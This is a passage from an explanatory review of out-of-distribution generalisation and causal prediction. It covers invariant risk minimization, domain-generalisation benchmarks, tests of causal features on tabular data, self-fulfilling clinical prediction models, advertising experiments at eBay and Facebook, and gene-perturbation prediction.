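|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1, cows | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Country 2, cows | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The signs are reversed for camels. Neither A nor B alone has a stable relationship with the animal, but their sum does. The best weight on the sum is the same in both countries, so IRM would keep A + B alongside the shape of the animal. In a third country where cows have averages of −3 and −1, the sum would indicate the wrong animal. A third training environment in which both averages were 1 would have ruled out every combination of A and B.

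Each new environment rules out one more direction in this way, so a dataset of photographs with hundreds of unstable features might need hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee for the linear case that also needs many environments, but they called it pessimistic because two had been enough in their experiments.

When the features are mixed non-linearly, even that guarantee no longer holds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. When there are many unstable features, almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In an environment far from all the training ones, nearly every input falls outside that region, and the predictor fails wherever ERM would. The theorem shows that the penalty can't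 exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorise them.

### When the practical version does worse than ordinary training

Kamath and colleagues' own counterexample needs no memorisation and only two bits of input. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, which stands for the digit, is wrong about Y 10% of the time in every environment. The second, which stands for the colour, is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test. The losses are half the mean squared error, with unlimited data:

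| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM has slightly higher training loss than ERM but, as intended, the same loss in every environment. Practical IRM relies on colour even more than ERM does. When the digit bit stays at +1 and the colour bit changes from +1 to -1, ERM's output falls from 0.94 to 0.45, while practical IRM's falls from 0.96 to 0.29.

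The exact constraint compares the average of Y between environments at each value of the representation. The practical constraint checks only the slope in each environment, which here is a linear function of how often colour is wrong. Any predictor with zero slope at two different rates therefore has zero slope at every rate, so more environments can't exclude it. They can only change which of the remaining predictors has the lowest average loss. Practical IRM selects the invariant predictor if colour is wrong between 29% and 71% of the time on average in training, so colour must already be a poor guide to the label.

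The harm in this example affects only the confidence of the predictions. ERM, exact IRM and practical IRM all follow the digit when the bits disagree, so all three are right 90% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on Coloured MNIST with these rates, practical IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. The example shows that practical IRM can't be assumed to be a safe default, but it doesn't show that IRM is usually worse than ERM.

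Sampling noise causes a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed the error rates by at most half a percentage point, to imitate a finite sample. After that change, only the predictor that always outputs zero met the slope constraint exactly. The IRMv1 penalty allows small violations, so a moderate λ can still work.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains when IRM should help. If P(Y | X) is the same in every environment and only the distribution of inputs changes, IRM and ERM approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If some features are effects of the target, or share a hidden common cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM can get as close as desired to the invariant predictor in linear and polynomial models. The proof requires the number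 of environments to grow at least in proportion to the number of input dimensions, so it doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues. An earlier version of the proof for linear models contained an error, which Ahuja and colleagues say they have fixed without changing the main findings.

Their experiments used four versions of Coloured MNIST. IRM and ERM did about equally well when selection linked colour to a label that the digit fully determined. IRM did better in the other three, where colour was an effect of the label, shared a common cause with it, or both. But in the common-cause version IRM's error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

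### Comparisons on photographs

A method meant for unseen environments has to be tested on environments that supplied no training data. Its accuracy on them is called *out-of-domain accuracy*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard test with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing a model's settings. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules, which made their results hard to compare. When carefully implemented, ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

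That result is now six years old, but the scores in circulation still look much the same. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and OfficeHome covers art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists scores for PACS, and *DSP-Reg* (2026) for OfficeHome:

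| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| Group-robust training | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| Risk extrapolation | not listed | 66.4% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 64.3% |

The PACS figures come from earlier papers, so they do not independently confirm the DomainBed result. Some methods score higher than ERM, such as CORAL, which matches the statistics of the learned features across environments and scores 86.2% on PACS.

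Researchers regularly report new methods with larger gains, and at least one of these gains shrank when others repeated the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both published and reproduced scores for TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. The published score for IB-ERM, which adds an information-bottleneck penalty to ordinary training (ERM), was 56.4%, about ten points above the usual ERM score of 46.1%. In the reproduction, IB-ERM scored 50.3% and ERM scored 49.0%. On OfficeHome, the reproduced IB-ERM score was 1.5 points lower than ERM's.

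*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) is a more careful test of a different method, which rescales features separately for each environment. In 384 planned runs, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 3 points below ERM's on all four datasets, though with so few datasets the difference was not statistically significant. These results give little reason to expect IRM, risk extrapolation or group-robust training to beat ERM on collections of this kind.

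### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shift

Such results are evidence against these methods only if the benchmarks contain the problem the methods are meant to solve. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction, drawn from earlier work on benchmarks, between *diversity shift* and *correlation shift*. In a diversity shift, the test inputs are of a kind absent from training, but the process that generates the data is unchanged. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data weakens or reverses. A move from photographs to sketches is mostly a diversity shift, while Coloured MNIST is a pure correlation shift.

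A model can score higher on a benchmark by relying on the spurious feature. On Coloured MNIST, a predictor that follows shape is right 75% of the time, and one that follows colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label. If colour agreed with the label in 85% of the test images, the colour predictor would be ten points more accurate. The shape predictor, which is the invariant one, is more accurate only when agreement falls below 75%, so ERM would still look like the better method if the correlation weakened but agreement stayed above that level.

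Averaging over environments can also hide the failure. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examines a version of Coloured MNIST with three environments, where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Standard algorithms do well on the first two and badly on the third, so their average accuracy looks tolerable. Adding a fourth environment with 70% agreement leaves a large gap between the worst and median accuracy. Adding one with 20% agreement instead nearly closes the gap, because the training data then include a reversed correlation even when the 10% environment is held out for testing. The same algorithms can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which environments the designer includes.

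Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested why ERM might do well on photographs. When people label pictures, the picture causes the label, and annotators in different places tend to follow the same rules. P(label | picture) may then be nearly the same everywhere, and Ahuja and colleagues expect IRM to have no advantage in that case. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to help more when the label comes from something other than the picture, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

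*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar division between datasets. According to its theory, these methods should do better when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in Coloured MNIST, in CelebA's hair colours, and in Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so they fit the theory less well. But IRM's advantage over ERM was small even on the paper's own version of Coloured MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69%, each with a standard deviation of more than two points across runs. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91% and 90%. The theory may well be right about which datasets suit IRM, but on this evidence the gain can be small even on a suitable dataset.

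The test environment may also not be truly unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, although the networks in these comparisons usually start from them. If the pretraining images resemble those in the test environment, a high score may partly reflect earlier exposure, both for ERM and for the methods compared with it.

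## Tests of causal features on real data

Researchers can test directly whether causal features predict better in new environments by using tables of personal data, which benchmarks made of photographs don't allow. Each column in a table has a plain meaning, such as age or occupation, and there is usually some research on what influences what. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt ran this test on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained predictors in one or more environments and tested them in a held-out environment, such as a region or a group of schools.

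### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Their *arguably causal* set includes these features and adds those whose influence may run in both directions and those that plausibly but not certainly affect the target. A feature is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue. They based the labels on published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner.

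One task is to predict whether a person has a diagnosis of diabetes, with racial groups as the environments:

| Label | Features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | education, former smoking, sex, marital status | research links each to the risk of diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to change them |
| Arguably causal (in addition) | obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care | they affect the risk, but a diagnosis can also change them |
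| Anti-causal | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance | diabetes raises the risk of the illnesses, and its costs encourage people to get insurance |

The causal set is so strict that it leaves out obesity, a well-known risk factor for diabetes, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. When the target is income, the causal set contains only age, gender, race and place of birth. Education and occupation are only arguably causal because income may also affect them. College costs money, and income from other sources can affect which job someone takes. The theoretical guarantees for causal predictors require all the causal parents, so the arguably causal set is probably the fairer test of the theory, even though some of its features may not be causes.

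### Models and selection

Nastl and Hardt trained 12 methods on each feature set, or 23 in the eight tasks with several usable training environments. The methods included tree ensembles, neural networks designed for tabular data, group-robust training, IRM and risk extrapolation. For each method they tried 50 settings and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy in the training environments, so the held-out environment did not influence the settings. They did use that environment to select methods for the final comparison, which includes those with the best combinations of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy for each feature set. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

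### All features did best

In all 16 tasks, predictors with every available feature had the highest accuracy both in the training environments and in the held-out one, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in every task. The size of the differences varied a lot:

| Task | Held-out environment | Number of features: all, arguably causal, causal | Range of out-of-domain accuracy |
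|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23, 15, 4 | about 60% to 80% |
| Diabetes | other racial groups | 25, 17, 4 | about 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Unemployment | people without a high-school diploma | 26, 21, 11 | about 95% to 96% |

The ranges cover all three feature sets and a constant predictor that gives everyone the more common label. The choice of features mattered a lot for income. For diabetes, the range was only about one percentage point, so the best predictor was barely more accurate than guessing that nobody has the disease.

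In 7 of the 16 tasks, predictors trained on the causal features did little more than give everyone the more common label. The causal features may still have carried information, because accuracy ignores any information that doesn't change a guess. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes and some feature triples the odds. A person with that feature has a 31% chance of diabetes, so the most accurate guess is still no. If a second feature triples the odds again, the chance rises to 57% and the guess becomes yes. Accuracy therefore puts small feature sets at a disadvantage. However, the main findings also held for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes.

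Nastl and Hardt found no sign that predictors using only causal features, even if they are less accurate overall, lose less accuracy when they move to a new environment. In seven tasks, the drop in accuracy was significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only when the target was death in hospital, where the predictor gave everyone the majority label. The drop of such a predictor depends only on how common that label is in each environment, so it is not evidence of whether a relationship is stable. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

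Five tasks had clearly anti-causal features. Models using only these features did no better than the constant predictor in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the held-out environment. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call "astounding". The odds calculation suggests how both results can be true. High blood pressure may be too weak a sign of diabetes to change any prediction by itself but strong enough to change some when combined with risk factors such as smoking.

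The researchers probably mislabelled some features, so they checked how much the errors could affect the results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. The only exception to the main result was in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new schools, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

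Algorithms did not improve on the features the researchers had chosen. In the eight tasks where IRM, risk extrapolation and similar methods could run, none of them outperformed standard training with the arguably causal set. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks. It rejected every subset of features in four of them and found no causes in a fifth. In the sixth, which was predicting unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. The second of these is a result of unemployment.

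The four rejections suggest that these datasets contain no invariant relationship for a causal predictor to use. However, the income and unemployment tests each used more than 100,000 records, and a test on that many records can reject invariance over differences too small to affect prediction.

### What kind of shift this was

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". The guarantee for causal predictors requires that the data include every causal parent and that the target's mechanism stay unchanged, and they doubt that typical tabular data meet both conditions. The way the environments were defined supports that doubt. In the hypertension task, for example, the held-out people are overweight or obese, and excess weight is itself a likely cause of hypertension. Even a correctly identified cause can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt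 give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

They also argue that proponents of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which these methods succeed. One candidate they mention is a set of hospital records in which a new clinical information system changed how staff recorded measurements in 2008. Predictors trained on data from 2001 and 2002 performed much worse after the change if they used the raw measurements, but continued to perform well if experts had first grouped the measurements into clinical concepts. This supports causal modelling only if those concepts reflect causal relationships, which nobody has established.

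All 16 tasks used existing differences between populations, and nobody intervened to change a feature. The study therefore tests how well models predict in new places, not what happens when a feature is changed. High blood pressure may improve predictions of diabetes in every racial group, but if it is an effect of diabetes, a drug that lowers it will not prevent the disease. A hospital can use the study's results to decide whom to screen, but not what to treat.

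### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting datasets, the three where causal features had done worst relative to all features. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of each feature's *concept shift*, a change between environments in the distribution of the target given the feature. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the coverage data. Many features with neither label had little or no concept shift, so it is unsurprising that a predictor could gain from using them.

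Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or hidden confounders are distorting the relationships. A third possibility, because the plots treat each feature separately, is that age has an unstable relationship with health coverage simply because the other causes of coverage differ between the two populations. Similarly, in the earlier example, rain caused wet streets in both towns, but the relationship was unstable because one town had more roofs.

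They also reversed the main result in a simulation. The target was

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all features did better than one on x alone. With s = −1, the regression on x alone did better.

A complete reversal isn't necessary for this. Suppose the noise has variance 1, r is independent of x and averages zero, and V is the variance of b·r. With plenty of training data, the mean squared errors are then

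x alone: 1 + s²V

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V

The causal predictor is better whenever s is below 1/2, so the other features only need to lose more than half their original influence. But if we read the equation as a mechanism, r also causes y, and its effect changes. In this simulation, x differs from r only in that its relationship to y is stable, so the result would be the same if x were the non-causal feature.

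Machlanski and colleagues criticise the 16-task study for not checking that causal features were stable before using them. This is a fair objection if the aim is to test the theory, which only covers stable mechanisms. It matters less to someone choosing features for a new hospital, who can't check stability there without labelled data. The study is still useful to that person because it shows that expert opinion about causes was not a good way to choose features in these datasets.

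### Proxies for hidden common causes

Reddy and colleagues (ICLR 2026) attribute the results to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between environments. For example, a state's economic policies can affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps, but the dataset does not record those policies. Other features can then act as proxies for the hidden cause.

The 16-task study contains some evidence for this. Removing certain non-causal features significantly reduced out-of-domain accuracy. These included year and marital status for predicting income, state of residence for hypertension, and hospital for sepsis. Nastl and Hardt suggest that year and state carry information about economic conditions, and that different hospitals serve populations with different risks.

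In the simulation where a hidden common cause reversed the slope of a pooled regression, Reddy and colleagues recovered the correct direction of the relationship by adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, as inputs to the regression. Adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

Their theory uses *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let E be the environment, Ŷ the prediction, and φ the representation of the features that the predictor has learned. Then

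I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½ × [I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)]

The first term is the information the features give about the target within an environment. The second is information in the features that the final prediction does not use. The bracket concerns differences between environments, and its last term is the concept shift. A good proxy reduces concept shift because, once the predictor has information about the hidden cause, knowing the environment adds less information about the target.

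Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracketed term is zero when a hidden common cause shifts and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. If so, the best strategy would be to learn as much as possible about the target within each environment, rather than look for one relationship that holds in all of them.

The equation is an identity, but the claim about the bracket does not hold in general. Suppose two states have equal populations. In one, everyone is poor and receives food stamps, and in the other, nobody is poor or receives them. Poverty then predicts food stamps perfectly in the pooled data, which provides one bit of information. It provides none within either state, so the whole bit comes from the bracket.

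The measurements of shift are also doubtful. In the 2025 preprint, the estimated concept shift is about 2 in seven of eight datasets, although a binary target carries at most one bit. Reddy and colleagues found every kind of shift in all eight datasets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding, but selection into the data could produce the same pattern.

Their accuracies are easier to interpret. The table gives in-domain and then out-of-domain accuracy, averaged over eight of the 16 tasks:

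| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
| Group-robust training | 80.9%, 69.6% | 83.8%, 73.5% | 78.4%, 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4%, 56.6% | 62.3%, 63.5% | 59.7%, 63.1% |

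The strict causal set had the lowest out-of-domain accuracy with every method, 2.7 to 7.1 points below all features. The arguably causal set did slightly better than all features with the neural network, group-robust training and risk extrapolation. But with the last two, the extra features also lowered accuracy in the training environments, so an unstable relationship is not the obvious explanation. These accuracies are averages over five random settings, and poor settings may explain the drop.

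The theory of unstable features predicts that the extra features will help in the training environments and do harm elsewhere. Only the neural network fit this pattern, and the harm was about half a percentage point. XGBoost, the most accurate method, did best with all features.

### Choosing features for each environment

Because a proxy can become unreliable, Zuo and Wang propose *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, which decides in each new environment which features to use. The basic version has four steps:

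1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of features, using the pooled data from all training environments.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and summarise the features, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose the subset with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and apply the rule, either by using the chosen predictor or by taking a weighted average of several.

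The user doesn't need to know which features are causes, but the training data must include some environments in which the proxy fails, or the rule can't learn when to drop it. A version for many features gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 instead of trying every subset.

Zuo and Wang tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each of 730 days as an environment. They compared it with fixed predictors and with a *contextual predictor*, whose coefficients can all change with the summary:

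| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 |
| Least squares with all features | 35.08 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 |

Adaptive selection had about 4% less error than least squares, and the contextual predictor had about 13% less. Invariant causal prediction found no causes in any of the five rounds of testing, so it always predicted the average. These results are good evidence that adapting to the day helps, but they provide little evidence about when to trust non-causal features, because all four weather measurements could plausibly affect how many people cycle.

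Adaptive selection, which chooses among fixed predictors, is safer in an unfamiliar environment than a contextual predictor, which changes every coefficient. In a simulation where the shifts in training were as large as those in the test, the contextual predictor had the lower error, 1.81 compared with 2.11. When the training shifts were at most half as large, its error rose to 2.36, while that of adaptive selection stayed at 2.11. Adding eight irrelevant features to the original simulation raised the contextual predictor's error to 3.02 and that of adaptive selection to 2.15.

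The second test on real data predicted the logarithm of personal income from census records, treating each American state and Puerto Rico as an environment. Adaptive selection had an error of 0.6140, the contextual predictor 0.6134 and least squares 0.6165. The differences were small compared with the variation between groups of held-out states. Both adaptive methods had learned their own summaries of the features. When Zuo and Wang used a fixed summary instead, adaptive selection's error rose only to 0.6152, but the contextual predictor's rose to 1.1792. Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for adaptive selection and 0.78 for least squares with every feature.

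## When a prediction is used to choose an action

Adaptive selection and the other methods tested on census and hospital records only had to predict correctly for people in a new place. But hospitals and companies usually want predictions to help them decide something, such as which patients to admit or whom to show an advertisement. The decision changes a variable, called the treatment, whose usual causes helped produce the pattern in the records.

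Suppose doctors gave treatment a to patients with features x with probability π(a | x), and nothing outside x influenced both their choice and the outcome. A predictor trained on their records estimates

P(Y | x) = Σ_a π(a | x) × P(Y | x, do(a))

The predictor gives an average of P(Y | x, do(a)) over the possible treatments, weighted by how often doctors used each one. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs the separate value for each. If the doctor then uses the predictor to choose treatments differently, the weights π change, and so does the average, even though every patient would still respond to each treatment as before.

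### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

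The rule matched the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. The doctors on the project attributed this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, qualifies this explanation with "probably". The doctors also thought that people with asthma may notice trouble breathing sooner and so reach a hospital earlier. If the doctors were right about intensive care, a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would remove much of the reason their risk was low.

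Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, the model will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients. But whether to send an asthma patient home depends on the 20% risk, which no analysis of these records could recover because they include no asthma patients who went without intensive care.

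On one dataset, the project's neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could see and change its weight on asthma, whereas they had no way to find out what else the neural networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project and found the asthma pattern again. In the newer model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation.

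The model lets an expert delete the contribution of asthma or redraw it by hand. This is a sensible precaution, but it only works for patterns that look wrong to a doctor, and the new value comes from the expert's judgement. Test data from the same hospitals can't confirm the correction, because the asthma patients in it also received intensive care. The corrected model would probably score slightly worse on that data.

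### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

Checking a model's accuracy after a hospital has started using it may not reveal that its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. It predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and so stops treating fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment.

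Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and the hospital has treated all of them until now. Radiotherapy makes no difference to six-month survival for slow-growing tumours, which is 70% either way, but raises it from 20% to 40% for fast-growing ones. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 70% and 40%, and the hospital now treats only patients above 50%:

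| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| Patients whose outcome the model guesses correctly | 65% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The AUC here is the chance that a random survivor had a higher predicted survival than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model scores better on both measures because the patients with low predicted survival now do even worse.

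Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and *harmful* if some group's outcomes get worse. Their proofs cover a simple setting where one yes-or-no feature splits patients into two groups and the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. In this setting, if the treatment never hurts either group, a model used to treat only patients with a good predicted outcome is always self-fulfilling, however accurate it was on the old records. A strong validation study therefore can't rule this out.

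A check of *calibration*, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would have shown that something had changed, because only 20% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive. But calibration also fails when predictions lead to effective treatment. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients will have a heart attack, and doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, so the 30% prediction is now wrong, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If a hospital took this as a fault and retrained the model on the new records, the predicted risk for the same group would be 15%. A hospital that treated only patients above 20% would then repeat the asthma mistake and stop giving this group the drug.

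So the same change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | benefit | harm |
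| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | harm | benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcomes. They call such a model useless for making decisions, which seems slightly too strong. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

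Their simulations show that harmful self-fulfilling models can arise with treatment effects of ordinary size, but they don't measure how often hospitals use such models. Doctors do follow the practice that makes these models possible. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer specifically to avoid over-treating patients with a poor predicted outcome. Whether this helps depends on what the treatment would have done for those patients, and finding out requires comparing patients treated with and without the score.

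### Advertising at eBay and Facebook

Advertisers can waste a lot of money reaching people who would have bought anyway. eBay used to bid on more than 100 million search terms and paid for each click on its ads. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, who then worked at eBay's research lab, measured what the company got in return.

For the main experiment, eBay stopped these ads on Google for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US market areas. It left out searches containing the word "eBay", which it tested separately. The researchers compared the change in sales in those areas with the change in the other 142. An algorithm matched the test areas to control areas with similar past sales, so the choice of areas was not purely random, but sales in the two groups had followed the same trend before the test.

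Sales to people who had clicked on an ad within the previous 24 hours fell by more than 72% in the test areas. Total sales hardly moved. The estimated effect of the ads was to raise sales by 0.66%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers converted this into a return on investment and compared it with what eBay would have concluded from its records before the test:

| Method | Return on investment |
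|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on advertising spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, adjusted for area and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

The experimental estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. It is based on public estimates of about $2.88 billion in yearly American revenue and $51 million in ad spending, because eBay's own figures were confidential. At those figures, an extra 0.66% of sales is worth about $19 million, or 37 cents for every dollar spent on ads. By the same formula, the first regression implies that the ads produced about three quarters of eBay's American revenue, which is implausibly high.

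The gap arises because the intention to buy affects both ad spending and sales. People who are about to buy something on eBay search for it, click on an ad and buy it. Since eBay paid for each click, its spending rose whenever more people wanted to buy. Adjusting for area and date removed some of this common cause but did not account for individual shoppers' intentions. The ads did bring in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had no detectable effect on more frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the spending. Targeting the ads with a model that predicted purchases perfectly would have directed them to these frequent buyers.

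The searches that contained "eBay" were an extreme case. When eBay stopped buying ads for these searches on two other search engines, 99.5% of the clicks came through the free search results instead. All of these findings are short-term, and eBay was already famous, so the same ads might pay off for a new company.

The eBay regressions were fairly crude, and a better observational method might have done better. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this possibility on 663 randomised trials of advertising at Facebook. For each trial, they also estimated the effect from observational data and compared the two answers. They measured effects as *lift*, the percentage by which the ads increased some outcome. Gordon and colleagues give these medians for outcomes early, midway and late on the path to a purchase:

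| Outcome | Lift in the trials | Error of the observational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Midway | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Late | 6% | 62 percentage points |

The typical error was between four and ten times as large as the typical effect. Gordon and colleagues conclude that state-of-the-art observational methods could not recover the effect of Facebook ads, and may not be able to until platforms record the ad-auction features that determine who sees which ad. Those features could be hidden common causes.

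### Switching genes on and off

Cell biologists can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity, or *expression*, of thousands of other genes changes, so they don't have to rely on observational data. But they can't test every combination of genes, since even 100 genes make 4,950 pairs. A model that predicted the results of experiments nobody has run would therefore be very useful.

Several groups have tried to build a predictor of gene perturbation effects from a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on broad data and adapted to particular tasks. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five single-cell foundation models and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. Only two of the foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict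 these effects. The researchers adapted the other three by adding a linear layer.

The first test used an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The test compared them with two baselines that used no data on pairs. One always predicted no change. The other, the additive baseline, summed the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If gene A doubles the expression of a third gene and gene B triples it, the additive prediction for the pair is six times the normal level.

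Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline across five random splits of the pairs. The additive baseline can't predict *interactions*, in which a pair's effect differs from the sum of the single effects, so the deep models could have improved on it there. The full data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000. None of the models identified them better than the no-change baseline did. That baseline is competitive here because its prediction falls furthest below the sum where the single effects are large, and in the most common interactions the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

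In a second test, the deep models predicted the effects of turning down single genes that were absent from the training data. The baselines were a simple linear model and the average expression over all the training experiments, which gives the same prediction whichever gene is turned down. No deep model consistently beat either baseline on the three datasets.

All of these models had access to interventional data, so purely observational training does not explain their failure. The foundation models were pretrained on measurements of millions of cells. For the test on pairs, they then had results from 162 interventions, 100 on single genes and 62 on pairs. UCE kept its pretrained weights, but the layer that turned its output into a prediction was fitted to the same interventions. However, 162 interventions is not many for a large network.

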